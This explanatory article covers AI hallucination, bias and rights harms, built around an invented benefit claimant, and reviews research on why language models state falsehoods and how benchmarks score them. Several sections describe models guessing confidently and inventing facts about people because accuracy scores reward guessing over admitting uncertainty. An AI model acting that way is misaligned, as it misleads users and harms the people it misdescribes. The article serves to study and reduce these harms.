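# Hallucination, bias and denial of rights: how AI errors harm individuals

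## What hallucination, bias and denial of rights mean

Public agencies, employers and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to answer questions, write up interviews and select cases for review. Such a system can harm a person by producing a falsehood about them or about the rules that apply to them (hallucination). It can err more often for some groups than for others (bias). Its output can also contribute to a decision that takes away something the law guarantees (denial of rights). A single case can involve all three harms.

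Ines Duarte, an invented applicant, hurt her back in a warehouse and wants to claim a disability benefit. Before applying, she asks the benefit agency's chatbot whether she may keep her five-hour Saturday job. It tells her that any paid work ends a claim. The rule actually allows eight hours a week, so she gives up the job unnecessarily. An assessor then interviews her by phone, and software turns the call into a written summary. Duarte said that she can walk about fifty metres before she has to stop, but the software wrote that she walks every day for exercise. The agency awards the benefit anyway. Two months later, a risk score computed partly from that summary flags her as a likely fraud, and the agency stops her payments without phoning her first. Its letter mentions a routine review but gives no reason.

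### Hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated falsehood produced by a generative model, one that composes new text, images or sound. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, compose text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use almost the same definition in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and give an example. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Each wrong answer was a proper date in the requested format, with nothing to mark it as a guess.

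"Hallucination" is still the common term, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers "confabulation". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) records a complaint that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software.

The chatbot and the summary each got something wrong in Duarte's case, but in different ways. The chatbot's answer contradicts the facts, here the regulations in force, while the summary contradicts the text or recording that the software received. An output can be factually correct and still contradict its source, or match its source and be factually wrong. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a model that receives a passage dating Google's founding to 2001 and answers 1998, which is the correct year but not the one in the passage. Matching the source matters a great deal in an official record.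 Even if Duarte did walk every day, the summary would still be a false account of the interview, because she never told the assessor so.

Researchers disagree about what a model's output should be compared with to decide whether it is a hallucination. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. It later widened to cover factual errors in general. They imagine a model given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where he lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies factual question answering would not, because it is true.

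Their solution is to require anyone who reports a hallucination to specify what counts as true (the reference), how much of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence if two conflict. An output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to the reference, while claims that cannot be settled from the reference count as unknown. This is easy for Duarte's summary because the recording is the reference, the software had all of it, and no other source overrides it. For the chatbot, the reference is the current regulations, which the model may never have received.

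*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, defines hallucination more narrowly, as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the supplied text. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 might still name Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host after the 2024 Paris games. *HalluLens* classes that as a factual error but not a hallucination, because the answer matches what the model learned. The distinction is useful to engineers because newer documents can fix outdated knowledge, whereas the fix for invention may be to have the model decline to answer. It is much less useful to Duarte. If the eight-hour rule came in last year and the chatbot's answer reflects the old rule, she has lost the same Saturday wages. The broader definition is better when the concern is harm to individuals.

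Liu and colleagues distinguish a wrong picture of the world from a confident answer that training has rewarded despite the model's uncertainty. They reserve "hallucination" for the wrong picture, while Kalai and colleagues treat overconfident guesses as central to the problem. Here too, a person reading the answer cannot tell which of the two lies behind it.

### Bias

Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats groups or in how often it makes errors about them. For example, worse summaries for people with a particular accent across thousands of interviews would be evidence of bias, but a single bad summary would not.

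Research on AI bias has often left the word "bias" undefined. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that their motivations were often vague or inconsistent. "Racial bias", for instance, covered problems with writing about a group, such as models that associated African American names with unpleasant words, as well as problems with how systems treated writing by its members, such as filters that rated tweets in African American English as more offensive.

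*Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) gives Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 definition of biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. "Unfairly" is the hard part to judge, since some differences have a good reason. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) allows for such differences by defining fair performance as equal across groups or "justifiably different", though someone still has to decide what justifies a difference.

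Bias can cause representational harm, which lies in how a system portrays a group, or allocational harm, which lies in what the group's members receive, such as loans, jobs, housing or benefits. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) cite image searches for "doctor" that returned more men than women. Such results can affect what people believe about women, even though nobody loses a job at the moment of the search. If the risk score stops payments to honest claimants of Duarte's background more often than to other honest claimants, the harm is allocational.

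As of 2020, there was less evidence on allocational harm than on representational harm. Of the papers that Blodgett and colleagues surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Many tested for stereotypes and assumed that these would lead to unfair résumé screening. They may, but that needs a separate test. Blodgett and colleagues also argue that a demeaning portrayal is harmful even if nobody loses a job over it.

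*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a system outputs from what happens as a result. Its categories of output are stereotyping (presenting a group's members as sharing a trait that supposedly marks a genuine member), demeaning (disempowering a group by setting it apart) and erasure (flattening real differences, as in denying that bisexuality exists). The resulting harm is that an unjust social hierarchy becomes more entrenched. Counting stereotyped sentences therefore measures the system's behaviour but doesn't establish its effect on people.

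Judging harm also requires a baseline, and NIST concentrates on cases where a person ends up worse off than they would have been without an AI system. This can happen when an agency trusts a tool equally for everyone, although it works poorly for speakers of some dialects.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Anti-discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. If the risk score added points for foreign birth, that would be disparate treatment on the basis of national origin. If it instead added points for frequent changes of address, and immigrants moved more often than other claimants, the rule would be neutral on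 its face. The dispute would then be about whether moving house predicts fraud, and whether another measure would work as well with less harm.

The American version of disparate impact goes back to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, which condemned job requirements that act as "built-in headwinds" but are unrelated to ability to do the job. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) applies the same reasoning to software that screens job applicants. It is an opinion piece by a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law. In one of its examples, which does not involve AI, the EEOC won relief in 2021 for women whom a trucking company had turned away because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test related to the job, and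 many of the women had already done such work successfully. Burrows stresses that an employer may keep a job-related requirement if there is no alternative that discriminates less.

Disparate impact matters for AI because a score can produce a large gap between groups even when it doesn't use race or sex as an input and nobody intends the gap. But federal support for the concept has shrunk. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its ban on methods with a discriminatory effect (Federal Register, 2025). The ban was part of its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. According to Harvard Law School, those regulations now prohibit only disparate treatment, although unequal outcomes can still help to prove intent. Other agencies made similar changes. The U.S. Department of Education objected that the old provisions let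 demographic data alone establish a violation, without any discriminatory policy or intent.

Employment law has changed less. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department found the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines inconsistent with Title VII, the part of the Act that covers jobs. The opinion is not a statute or court ruling and does not change Title VII, as the National Law Review points out. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines. Burrows rejects the department's claim that the disparate-impact doctrine forces employers to favour some groups, arguing that it protects workers of every race and sex and forbids only unjustified impact.

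### Denial of rights

A denial of rights is the loss of something the law entitles a person to, which makes it narrower than harm. No firm owes Duarte a job, so a rejection by itself does not deny her a right, though the firm does owe her consideration free of unlawful discrimination. By contrast, once she meets the statutory conditions for a benefit, she has a right to the money.

Her case involves five rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 contains four of them: equal treatment before the law, social security, a fair hearing, and protection against attacks on one's reputation. Treaties and national laws make these rights enforceable, and the details vary. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), for example, the US Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability payments before a full hearing if the person could have one afterwards. The fifth right, to accurate personal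 data, is newer. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand corrections. Duarte would want such a correction to the sentence about her daily walks.

People have a right to a fair procedure even when they have done something wrong. If Duarte had been cheating, the agency could still have wronged her by giving no reasons and no chance to reply. A false statement can also harm someone without clearly denying them a right. The chatbot's answer cost her wages, and whether she can recover them depends on how far her country's law holds an agency to its own bad advice.

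Often, an official could have caught a false output before it led to someone losing a right. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that less likely. If an assessor signs an AI summary of a call without listening to the call, any error in the summary becomes part of an official finding.

### Generative models, scoring systems and their errors

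Duarte's chatbot and summary run on a language model, while her risk score comes from a scoring system. A language model builds text piece by piece, each time predicting what is likely to come next given its training data and the text so far. A likely continuation may be false. A scoring system is a model or set of rules that gives each person a number or class used in a decision. It can only give someone the wrong number or class, and cannot invent a detail such as the daily walk. Consistent with this, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) reports that hallucination is less frequent when a model picks from a fixed list of options than when it writes freely.

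Hallucination and bias can now occur together, because a language model can also score people. An employer can paste in a stack of CVs and ask for a mark out of ten for each, with reasons. The mark can be biased like any other score, and because the reasons are generated text, they may cite an employment gap that isn't in the CV. NIST warns that such invented explanations can lead people to trust a wrong answer.

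A yes-or-no decision based on a score can turn out in four ways, whatever produces the score. In an invented example, an agency runs 100 claims through a fraud score, and 10 of them are fraudulent.

| | Flagged, payment stops | Not flagged, payment continues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claim | 8 (correct) | 2 (missed) | 10 |
| Honest claim | 9 (wrongly flagged) | 81 (correct) | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

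The base rate, how common fraud is in the group, is 10 in 100, or 10%. The false positive rate, the share of honest claimants whom the system flags, is 9 of 90, or 10%. The false negative rate, the share of fraudulent claims that it misses, is 2 of 10, or 20%. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is 8 of 17, or about 47%.

Duarte is one of the nine. The agency could truthfully say that its system wrongly flags only one honest claimant in ten, even though most of the people who lost their payments were honest. Both are true because honest claimants greatly outnumber fraudulent ones. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because the system gets 89 of 100 claims right, while one that flagged nobody would get 90.

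The table also doesn't show who bears the errors. Suppose that 60 of the 90 honest claimants grew up speaking the agency's language and 30, including Duarte, did not. If the score wrongly flags 3 of the 60 and 6 of the 30, the false positive rates are 5% and 20%, but every number in the table stays the same. A much cruder score might wrongly flag 30 of the 60 and 15 of the 30, a rate of 50% in both groups. An auditor who compared only those rates would find no bias, even though 45 honest people went without their money.

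A hallucination can affect everyone equally, as when a chatbot gives every visitor the same wrong rule about Saturday work. Even a score that never flagged an honest claimant could lead to a denial of rights if the agency stopped payments without notice or a chance to reply.

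## Why language models make false statements about people

A language model's training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In post-training, its developers adjust it towards the answers people want from an assistant. A false statement about Ines Duarte can originate in either stage, or later, when someone asks the model about her. Pretraining can produce one even if every sentence in the training text is true.

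### Learning from text

Language models give some false answers because they repeat errors in their training data. Kalai and colleagues list this among the causes as "garbage in, garbage out". A model could repeat a forum rumour about someone in the same way.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that even a model trained on error-free text should make certain kinds of error. The article, published in *Nature*, grew out of the 2025 preprint with the three wrong birthdays. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

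The proof connects writing statements with judging them. It uses a hypothetical test in which a judge sees one plausible statement at a time and decides whether it is valid. Half of the statements are valid and come from the same source as the training text. The other half are errors drawn at random from all plausible errors. A language model can serve as the judge because it gives every statement some probability of appearing in its output. It labels a statement valid when that probability exceeds 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. The misclassification rate is the share of labels that are wrong.

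The theorem then sets a minimum for the model's error rate, the share of its own output that is false:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. V/E is usually tiny for facts like birthdays, where one date is right and 364 are wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it labels valid and the total that the source text gives to them.

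The factor of 2 arises because each false statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test. If the judge labels one valid, its probability in the model's output is more than 1/E, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. The judge can also reject true statements because the model gives them too little probability. A calibrated model gives everything the judge rejects, true or false, the same total probability that the source text gives the rejected true statements. The true statements can account for at most V/E of that total, and the rest goes to false ones.

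Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, training could improve its predictions of the text by scaling those probabilities down or up together. This is a weak form of calibration, like checking whether a weather forecaster's predictions match the amount of rain on average, but not at each level of confidence.

In an invented example, the source text always gives one person's birthday correctly, but the sample that the model learned from happens to leave this person out. The valid answers are the right date and "I don't know", so V is 2 and E is 364. The table applies the formula to four possible models.

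| What the model answers | Misclassification rate | δ | Minimum error rate from the theorem | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, all equally likely | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always the right date | 0% | 0 | None | 0% |
| Always 1 January, which is wrong | 50.1% | 100% | None | 100% |
| Always "I don't know" | 50% | 100% | None | 0% |

The first model is calibrated but has not learned the date, and the theorem's bound almost equals its error rate. The second would need to have learned the date. The last two are badly calibrated, so the theorem does not bound their error rates, which are 100% for one and zero for the other.

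### Facts that appear only once

Language models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns that a model can learn from many examples. Birthdays follow no such pattern, and a person's name or home town doesn't reveal the date, so a model can give it reliably only if it was in the training data.

For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete bound. A pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. (The denominator here is all the birthday questions, including those it answers correctly.)

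Predicting a model's errors from the facts that appear only once in its training data relies on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. A birdwatcher whose notebook is full of species seen only once has probably not met many of the local species yet. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird will be a new species is the share of sightings that are of species seen only once. By the same logic, if a fifth of the birthday statements in a training set are for birthdays that appear only once, about a fifth of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays are not in the training set. If the model gives dates for them anyway, nearly all will be wrong. The model may well have memorised the birthdays that appear once, which the theorem uses only to estimate how many other facts are missing.

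The 20% figure is approximate because the full bound also subtracts 2/E, δ and a sampling-error term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The bound holds with 99% probability. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million birthday statements and below 8% with one million. The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about the one-off share.

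The 20% figure is an average, and the errors are spread unevenly. Einstein's birthday appears in a great many documents, and models seldom get it wrong. Other people's birthdays may appear only once, in a newspaper obituary. Kalai and colleagues also mention town meeting notes as a source of facts that aren't repeated elsewhere. How often a fact about someone is repeated depends largely on how well known the person is. The entire public record on Duarte might be one local news item about a warehouse accident. Almost anything else a stranger could ask about her is missing from the training text, and few readers would know enough to notice a wrong answer.

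Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained very simple models, which predict each word from the one before, on film facts such as actor, director and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate (here the share of all generated statements that were false) rose from about 0% to about 50%. It did not reach 100% partly because miscalibration also rose, which loosens the lower bound on hallucination.

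Researchers trained four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, employer and four other details. Biographies that recurred more often led to fewer hallucinations. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%, because the model became overconfident about the repeated facts and produced fewer doubtful ones. In the two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

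This is good evidence for the direction of the effect but weaker evidence for its size in current chatbots. The models were small and old, and Miao and Kearns found that the relationship varied too much between models to give a fixed formula. The journal lists two reviewers whose initials and institutions match those of Kalai and Vempala, who proved the original version of the bound. Repetition would do little to help Duarte, because it makes a model generate more text about the people in the repeated examples and adds no information about anyone else.

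### How far the theorem reaches

In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models that have had only pretraining, so the theorem does not show that all language models must hallucinate. They point out that anyone could build a system that answers from a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be poor at predicting ordinary text, which is what pretraining trains models to do.

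Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text is not enough either, and the theorem already allows for many of them. Such text shows a model how often people say they don't know something, but the model would need to learn when it lacks a fact itself.

Some of the theorem's assumptions are unrealistic, but they mostly cause it to underestimate the minimum error rate. Real training text contains errors, and people can state the same fact in many ways. Kalai and colleagues expect both to raise error rates above the theorem's minimum. The assumption that facts are random is a more serious limitation. A birthday is close to random, but a person's nationality, religion or job is not, and a model can use a surname to guess a nationality better than chance. Such guesses should lower the overall error rate, but the remaining errors will tend to follow stereotypes, which is worse for people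 who don't fit them.

The theorem also counts every error equally, so a biography with one wrong graduation year counts the same as one with an invented criminal conviction. A model with a low error rate could therefore still make the most damaging statements.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is the cause. They work with the earlier 2024 version of Kalai and Vempala's theory, which had no questions and no option to abstain. They instead propose "innovation", the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. In this framework, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. If it spreads its probability over many new statements, most of them will be false because true statements are rare. If it concentrates its probability on a few, it cannot distinguish the true ones from the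 false. If there are at least 1,000 unseen statements for every true one, their bound implies that, with 90% probability, at least 99% of the model's new output is false.

So giving up calibration does not help by itself, as the model that always answers 1 January also shows. But 99% is far too pessimistic for a real chatbot, because it depends on the 2024 theory's assumption that all statements outside the training data are equally likely to be true. A model trained on a report that Duarte hurt her back in March can write that she was injured in the first half of the year. That sentence may be new, but it follows from the training data. The framework also treats only what the source contains as true, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one.

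Das and Srivastava's experiment is not conclusive. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that innovation and hallucination rose together. But they counted output as hallucination if it did not look like a review, which is very different from a false claim about a person. They also acknowledge that the relationship may not hold for modern language models.

Language models also make errors about widely documented facts. They have often invented academic references, even though authors, journals and universities mention the same publication many times. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the one-off bound does not explain this. They suggest that a neural network stores titles and authors less well than a database would. If so, more text about someone will not always protect them, because a model can be trained on the right fact repeatedly and still attach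 it to the wrong person.

### Training towards preferred answers

Post-training gives a model feedback that pretraining lacks. People or other models rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answers more likely. According to Kalai and colleagues, post-training has reduced hallucinations, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback could reduce hallucination in a model that still produces new statements.

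Post-training can also undo calibration. In OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the model's probabilities after pretraining matched how often it was right. They matched less well after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. This change can help or hurt accuracy, because a model is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense whether it has learned to decline when it lacks a fact or to sound sure of a guess.

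Language models often guess when they don't know the answer, partly because most of the tests developers use to compare them score a lucky guess higher than "I don't know". In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. All three gave a wrong title. ChatGPT's answer included the right university, but DeepSeek's gave Harvard and Llama's gave MIT.

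### Answering a question about a person

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it answers instead of declining. Researchers looked for "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, and traced how they influence each other and the output.

The researchers found that the model declines to answer by default. One group of features, active for any question, pushes the model to respond that it has too little information. If the question concerns someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known entities become active and suppress this default, so the model answers. For an invented-sounding name, Michael Batkin, nothing suppresses the default and the model declines. To check that these features cause the behaviour, the researchers artificially activated the "known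 answer" features while asking about Batkin. The model then answered, quite consistently, that he plays chess.

The same thing can happen without interference. A name may be familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model has no other information about the person, and the model then produces a plausible guess. In effect, the default depends on whether the name is familiar, when it should depend on whether the model has the information needed to answer.

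This finding complicates the picture from pretraining, where the least documented people fare worst. After post-training, a complete unknown may be fairly safe because the model declines to answer. The people most at risk may be those who are partly known, such as a local councillor, a researcher or a court reporter, whose names appear often in text that contains little information about them. The answers about Kalai's dissertation would fit this pattern, though nobody has traced how they were produced. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The finding concerns one older model and a handful of names, so it is best treated as a plausible mechanism, and nobody knows how many real errors it accounts for.

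A model can also misstate a fact it has learned. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied this in three small open models, using trivia questions. They asked each question six times and counted the answer as known if the model was right every time. They then asked again after changing the surrounding prompt, for example by adding a polite request or an instruction to be accurate. The models got 3–14% of the known questions wrong. One version of Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

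Six correct answers to one style of prompt are an imperfect test of whether a model knows a fact, so Simhi and colleagues added a second test. They shifted the models' internal activity in a direction associated with correct answers. This adds no information, so it should help only if the model already has the fact. The shift corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions but only 5–7% of the errors on questions that the models had never answered correctly. This difference supports the distinction between errors made despite knowing the answer and errors made from ignorance, although most errors of both kinds remained.

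The models made 9–43% of their errors on known questions with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure. Training the models to follow instructions seems to have made this worse. In the basic version of Mistral, about 20% of errors on known questions had a certainty of at least 0.5, while in the instruction-trained version about 20% had a certainty of at least 0.9. High-certainty errors were also more likely than others to recur when the prompt changed. Asking a chatbot the same question about Duarte twice, or filtering out its low-confidence answers, would therefore miss some false answers.

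This result concerns trivia rather than personal information, and much larger models may behave differently. But it shows that models can be wrong even about facts in their training data.

### Errors that survive a web search

Many chatbots now search the web before answering. This is a form of retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to use in its answer. Retrieval can supply facts the model lacks, such as a birthday that appears in a single obituary, if the search finds the obituary. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucinations but say that it does not eliminate them. A model rewarded for guessing will still guess when the search finds nothing useful. Even after a good search, the model must work out whom each page is about, what it says that person did, and which statements it supports.

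A model that merges two people with the same name fails at the first of these steps. Suppose that a second Ines Duarte, in another city, has a conviction for benefit fraud. A search for the name returns pages about both women, and few news articles include a birth date or anything else that would tell them apart. If the model treats the pages as one person's history, it will write that a former warehouse worker with a back injury has a fraud conviction. Each half of that sentence is true of one of the women and is supported by a real page, so checking the claims one at a time would not reveal the error. The user's question may also contribute to the error. Kalai and colleagues note that their theory leaves out cases where the right answer depends on context the user never gave. "Who is Ines Duarte?" is such a case, and a careful model would ask which woman the user means.

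A model can also identify the right person but get their role wrong. In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had covered criminal trials for years, as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. A likely explanation is that his name often appeared near words such as "abuse" and "convicted", an association that does not show who did what. The names of the reporter, a witness and the defendant can all appear within a few lines of the same verdict, and a short summary has to keep their roles distinct. Witnesses, victims and whistleblowers face the same risk. More search results may increase it, since each additional article about the case repeats the link between the name and the crime.

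The third failure is in citations. A link beside a sentence suggests that the sentence came from the linked page, but a model can take a claim from its training, or from a different search result, and then cite a page on the same subject. That page may mention Duarte without supporting the claim, or may contradict it. To catch this, someone has to read the passage and compare it with the sentence, because the link can work and the page can contain her name even when the claim is unsupported.

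## Measuring and reducing false statements

A typical hallucination test is a list of questions with known answers. The tester puts each question to a model, and a grader, usually another language model, marks the response as correct, wrong or declined. The same three counts can produce very different "hallucination rates", depending on what the tester divides the number of wrong answers by.

### Reading a hallucination rate

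In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, describe a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including health and law. In the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions.

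Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra, whose rate on this test is 59%. The rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon is 4%. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get right, not among all questions. If Astra got 60 of 100 questions right, it would answer about 24 of the remaining 40 wrongly. At the same assumed accuracy, Argon would give fewer than two wrong answers.

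Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, at 79%. Its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is 67, so it gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. For Fable 5.2, that is about 12 out of 21, or 57%, almost the same as Astra's.

For a private person such as Ines Duarte, the rate may be a better guide than the 12 in 100, because it measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, which is the case for nearly every question about her. The test's questions are about professional subjects, though, and a model may be more likely to decline to answer when a question contains an unfamiliar name.

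The rate can also get worse as a model improves. A hypothetical model that gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong and declines 20 has a rate of 50%. If it learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 67%, although it gives the same number of false answers. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026 the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

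Hallucination rates from different tests are not comparable, so buyers cannot use them to compare one developer's model with another's. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the figure had dropped to 2% within hours, while the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol had gone from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available models' performance. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same two models at 51% and 92%. Both sets of numbers could be accurate if the tests used different questions and denominators.

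The 51% rate for GPT-6 Astra and the 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra come from different versions of the same test. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' net scores, so the higher rate doesn't show that the newer model guesses more.

Developers might also train on the test questions. Artificial Analysis (2025) published 600 of them and kept the rest private. Across 86 models, the average net scores on the public and private questions were within 0.2 points of each other, so there is little sign so far that developers have trained on the public ones.

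### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this scoring, guessing raises a model's average score however unsure it is. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer.

Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes first, though it made more than three times as many false statements. Kalai and colleagues also reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer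 that contains factual errors.

The old remedy, familiar from school exams, is to deduct points for errors. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and declining earns 0. A model that is right with probability p expects p − L(1 − p) points from answering. Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which means when

p > L/(1 + L) = t

With L = 3, the threshold t is 3/4, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. A test can create the same incentive by giving t points for declining and nothing for an error, because answering then raises the expected score only if p is greater than t.

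The penalty for an error should depend on the harm it would do. Artificial Analysis's net score uses a penalty of 1, so a model raises its expected score by stating anything that is more likely true than false. That rule might be acceptable in a pub quiz, but it is far too lax for deciding whether to tell someone that Duarte has a fraud conviction. A threshold of 99%, and so a penalty of 99, seems more appropriate there.

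Kalai and colleagues propose including the penalty for errors in each test question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can guess or decline accordingly. When they told GPT-5-mini that errors carried no penalty, it stopped declining to answer, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's.

### What happens when the scoring rule is stated

Kalai and colleagues examined whether different scores would favour developers adopting a simple method for reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, then checks whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the first answer stands, and otherwise the response becomes "I don't know".

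They ran this in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models. The table compares results with and without the check. The share of wrong answers is calculated from the published scores by subtracting the score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer from the accuracy.

| Model | Right answers per 100, rule not stated | Wrong answers per 100, rule not stated | Accuracy when told that errors cost nothing |
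|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 71% → 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 50% → 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 49% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 46% → 47% |

The check lowered every model's accuracy because each lost some right answers. GPT-5 gave 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, but accuracy scores count only the right answers. A developer trying to rank high on an accuracy leaderboard would reject the method.

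When each question included the scoring rule, the result reversed, and the check raised every model's score whether the penalty was 0, 1, 3 or 9.

The last column, where the result reverses at zero penalty, measures a slightly different technique from the others. Declining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so for that case the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. At a penalty of 1, the check raised scores even when the models did not know the rule, with GPT-5 going from 5 to 28 points per 100. Most of the change in verdict at that penalty therefore comes from deducting points for errors. Stating the rule adds a fair way to test whether a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline when it isn't.

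Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the question stated the rule. They would have scored higher by declining every question. An instruction to answer only when 75% sure therefore helps less than it should, because the models overestimate how likely they are to be right.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they talk to a chatbot. Duarte wouldn't state one, but her benefit agency could include one in the standing instructions that its chatbot receives with every question. The experiment did not test that arrangement.

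### Tests on one man and on things that don't exist

*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) comes closer to measuring false statements about a private person than general knowledge questions do. Monperrus, a software researcher, asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus", without web search, and checked the answers against his own life. He reports testing 29 models, although his full ranking lists 33. Thirteen of the 33 made no errors, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4 made at least nine, among them awards he never won and an interest in photography. GPT-4 gave his year of birth as 1978 instead of 1981. Several models credited him with software that other people wrote.

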